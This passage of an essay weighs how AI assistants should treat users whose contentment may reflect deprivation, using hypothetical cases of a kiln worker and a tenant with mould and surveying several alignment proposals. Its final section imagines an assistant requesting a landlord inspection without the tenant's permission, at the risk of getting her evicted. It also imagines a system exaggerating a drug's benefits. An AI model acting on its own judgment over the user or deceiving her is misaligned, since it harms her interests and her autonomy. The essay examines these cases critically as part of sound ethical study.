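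Collecting this information would mean asking people why they chose as they did. In one of Edelman and colleagues' examples, an assistant talks to someone about health and learns that the person cares about vitality and joy rather than living as long as possible. An assistant could similarly ask Jayamma what she dislikes about the promoted job. If she can't name anything, her opinion may depend only on the kiln's rule. If she says she would miss working alongside her friends, that reason would remain even if the rule changed.

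Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They compare it to a grammar, which restricts what counts as a sentence without determining what anyone should say. But deciding what counts as a value is more contentious than deciding what counts as a sentence. If Jayamma thinks men should be in charge at work, a faithful record of her reasons would show the assistant why she is content, but not whether she would be better off with the promotion.

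### Measuring how a life is going

Developers could also measure people's lives more directly. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues propose asking people about many aspects of their lives, then using their stated preferences to weight each one. They compiled 136 aspects from philosophy, psychology and economics, and had about 4,600 Americans choose between pairs of options that improved or worsened different aspects. The aspects with the highest estimated weights included family, health, security, freedom and living by one's values, as well as happiness and life satisfaction.

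For small changes, the index adds up the change in each aspect multiplied by its weight:

change in well-being ≈ *w*₁ × Δ*a*₁ + *w*₂ × Δ*a*₂ + …

where Δ*a* is the change in an aspect's rating and *w* is its weight. Suppose Nadia's choices give her health a weight of 3 and her satisfaction with her home a weight of 1. If a chatbot's reassurance raises that satisfaction by two points while the damp lowers her health by one, her index changes by (1 × 2) − (3 × 1), or −1. A system trained only on her satisfaction would count the same result as a gain of two points.

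The index captures losses that a single question about satisfaction would miss, and because its weights come from people's preferences, researchers don't have to decide how much health matters compared with freedom. But Nadia might rate her health 7 because she thinks everyone coughs in winter. Medical records could help correct her rating, but not the weights. A woman who has learned that freedom isn't for women may give it a low weight. Researchers could use the population's average weights instead, but they would then be overriding hers.

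*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) proposes combining people's own reports with evidence about their health, behaviour, relationships and institutions. This is broader than Loewenstein and Ubel's proposal to weigh happiness and choice together. Ruan would keep the measures visible instead of relying on a single score, and would set basic thresholds below which gains elsewhere can't make up for a loss, so contentment could never compensate for severe ill health. People would still have to agree on the thresholds, and a strict threshold could rule out choices that many people respect, such as a doctor's decision to work in an epidemic.

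In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues argue that AI systems should support flourishing as well as avoid harm. They work at universities and at companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They think current tests of flourishing rely too much on answers to single questions, and propose following users over time to see whether they become more capable and resilient or more dependent. In the short term, developers could check whether users feel more autonomous, and whether someone who has had help with a task can later do it alone. These measures would catch some harms that users approve of. But Nadia's assistant might have to monitor her health, moods and friendships for years to collect them, and she could reasonably refuse.

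### Judging advice by its results

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should align AI with people's aspirations instead of their revealed preferences. People say they want honest and accurate AI, but the evidence on flattery suggests that they often reward agreement. Kazeev and Phan would judge advice by its results where possible. A business plan should lead to a working business, and medical advice should improve the patient's health. The system would aim to be competent, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law.

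They also discuss adaptation across whole societies. In a survey in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, roughly nine in ten people said that people commonly got jobs through personal connections. Kazeev and Phan regard local acceptance of such practices as a rational response to bad institutions, but argue that an AI system that helped people adapt would strengthen those institutions. Similarly, an assistant that taught every woman at the kiln to get along with the foreman might help each of them a little but also prolong the rule against promoting women.

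The proposal is less useful to a contented person who hasn't asked for anything to change. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's own goal determines which results count. If Jayamma's goal is to stay on good terms with the foreman, an assistant can help her do that perfectly while she remains underpaid. Judging its advice by her pay would assign her a goal she doesn't have.

Kazeev and Phan's treatment of honesty is more useful here. A system rewarded for improving patients' health might learn to exaggerate a drug's benefits, because hopeful patients take their pills. Kazeev and Phan rule out such exaggeration however much good it would do, because they treat honesty as a limit and not as one benefit to weigh against others. Under that limit, an assistant could choose its words as carefully as a good doctor does, but it couldn't invent a danger to frighten Nadia into moving.

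### Real options

Ruan also argues that it isn't enough for a person to get what she appears to want. She needs meaningful options and an understanding of their consequences. She must also be able to refuse or leave, revise her aims, and take part in governing the systems that shape her choices. To check this, an AI system would need information about her circumstances, such as whether other kilns are hiring, what happens to women who complain, and whether she could pay the rent for a month without work.

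This approach treats a contented but deprived person with some respect, because it looks for faults in her situation before it looks for faults in her. If Jayamma could safely leave for a job with equal pay and chose to stay, we would have much more reason to trust her contentment. The requirement also applies to the assistant. Ruan warns that an AI system acting for someone could pursue her stated aim while gradually making it harder for her to change that aim.

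But people with real options can still have preferences that bad conditions have shaped, as the girl in Hawkins's example might. Keeping options open can also make it harder to settle, as it seems to have done for the patients with reversible ostomies. And an assistant often can't create the options a person lacks, such as a vacancy for Jayamma at another kiln.

### Who decides what is good for her?

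A system that overrides what Nadia says she wants needs a view of what is good for her, and in practice a company will often choose that view. A friend who thinks she knows better than Nadia may be wrong about one person, and Nadia can argue with her or stop taking her calls. A company that builds the same mistake into a popular assistant makes it about millions of people, many of whom won't know that the assistant is acting on a view of what is good for them. They didn't elect the company, and it makes money when they use the assistant.

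Mill trusted experienced judges to rank pleasures, but he didn't think they should run other people's lives. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argues that an adult has the greatest interest in his own well-being and knows far more about his own circumstances than anyone else can. When society overrules him, it relies on general presumptions that may be wrong, and outsiders may misapply them even when they are right. AI systems that learn from large numbers of people are especially likely to make this mistake about someone unusual. They would also probably overrule poor and disabled people most often, adding to the injustice of discounting their testimony.

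A view that seems enlightened now may look bad later. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, asks what would have happened if researchers had succeeded in building AI in 1956, given it their values and used it as widely as people use language models today. That AI would now seem repressive and might have slowed moral progress. In Freedman's own system, small models of different people's preferences vote on the AI's answers, and developers add models of new people as values change. This avoids making one generation's view of the good permanent. But the system follows changes in values whether or not they are improvements, so if most people came to accept unequal pay, the system would too.

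Even a system that defers to its users reflects somebody's values. A Lawfare article calls Claude's constitution aggressively Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, because of the weight it gives to privacy, self-determination and individual well-being. Edelman and colleagues add that developers could ask people to make infinitely many comparisons, so choosing which ones to ask about already requires some idea of what matters. Neutrality is therefore impossible, but a developer who chooses the questions still has less control over the result than one who ignores people's answers and decides for them.

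Consent is a better answer to the objection. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance that a user has authorised from goals that others impose on her. Someone who wants to stop drinking could tell her assistant to refuse if she asks it to order wine. The assistant would then follow her earlier instruction over her later one, without needing its own view of alcohol. But this doesn't work for someone who is content, since she has no reason to authorise help with changing her life. Laukkonen and colleagues leave open when an assistant may resist a user's stated preferences without her permission.

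The public could help choose the principles. Laukkonen and colleagues describe how about a thousand people, selected to be demographically representative, helped write principles for one of Anthropic's models. The resulting model showed less bias on several social dimensions and performed equally well on other tests. OpenAI also surveyed more than a thousand people worldwide and changed some of its guidelines, but rejected some of the participants' proposals as too risky. These projects make the choice of principles less arbitrary, though the companies still decide what to adopt. A majority can also be wrong about what is good for Nadia, and may care less about her than she does.

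The objection is much weaker if an assistant asks people questions, informs them and widens their options before it considers overriding them. Mill describes a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, someone may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the danger isn't certain, Mill thinks people should normally warn him and let him decide whether to cross. An assistant that tells Jayamma about a vacancy hasn't overridden her, so it doesn't need to know whether her contentment is adaptive.

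Informing people can also do harm. The assistant has to choose what to mention, and repeating it every day would put pressure on Nadia. New information can also raise someone's standards without improving their situation. If no landlord in the city repairs anything, telling Nadia how dry other people's homes are will only make her unhappy. So an assistant should ask whether she wants to hear about alternatives, and concentrate on those she could use. It should be more reluctant to stay silent about a serious danger to her health, because she can't decide whether to accept a risk she doesn't know about.

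Sometimes asking and informing people isn't enough. A person may be unconscious or too confused to understand the choice, or there may be no time to explain. An assistant may also have to refuse a request because it would harm others, but that isn't paternalism. For example, if Nadia's baby had trouble breathing, Nadia's contentment with the damp would not settle what to do.

### Nadia asks about paint

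Suppose Nadia lives alone, her standard is still 2, and the mould now makes her wheeze at night. She tells a new assistant that she is content with the flat and asks which paint will hide the stains. The assistant can also write to her landlord and request an inspection.

An assistant that follows her stated preference recommends a paint. An assistant trained on later approval might also recommend one, since she may be pleased with the bedroom as long as she doesn't connect it with the wheezing. She would probably also have been pleased if the assistant had arranged the repairs, so her later approval doesn't show which answer was better.

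Most of the other proposals favour telling her about the mould, for different reasons. An assistant that serves informed preferences would tell her because she may not know what is causing the wheezing. A good assistant, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues define it, would answer the question about paint, mention the mould and offer to help with the landlord. Claude's constitution supports much the same response. Kanwal and Tran's limits allow the assistant to correct her beliefs, but a strict cap on changing her preferences could stop it from saying much more. On Kazeev and Phan's proposal, the assistant doesn't need to question her goal, because competent advice about stains has to mention that paint won't hide mould for long if the wall stays damp.

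An assistant with a thick model of the tenant's values asks why she wants to hide the stains. If she is embarrassed when friends visit, she may be less content than she said. An assistant that applies Ruan's requirement checks whether the landlord could evict her for complaining and whether she could afford to live elsewhere. An assistant that follows Laukkonen and colleagues might offer to show her how to request an inspection, so she can do it herself next time.

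Suppose Nadia listens, says she understands, and still wants only the paint. The proposals now disagree more. An assistant that follows the standards of a good assistant helps her choose a paint, and perhaps mentions the damp again if she says her breathing is worse. An assistant trained to raise a well-being index still has a reason to press her, because her health is poor whatever she says. If it can act without her permission, it also has a reason to request the inspection itself. So does an assistant that estimates her informed preferences and concludes that she hasn't really understood.

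Requesting the inspection without telling her could get her evicted. She may know that the landlord evicted the last tenant who complained, and may have said she was content to avoid explaining this to a chatbot. An assistant that asked why she didn't want an inspection could find this out. It could then tell her whether the law protects tenants who complain, and help her look for somewhere else to live before anyone writes to the landlord.
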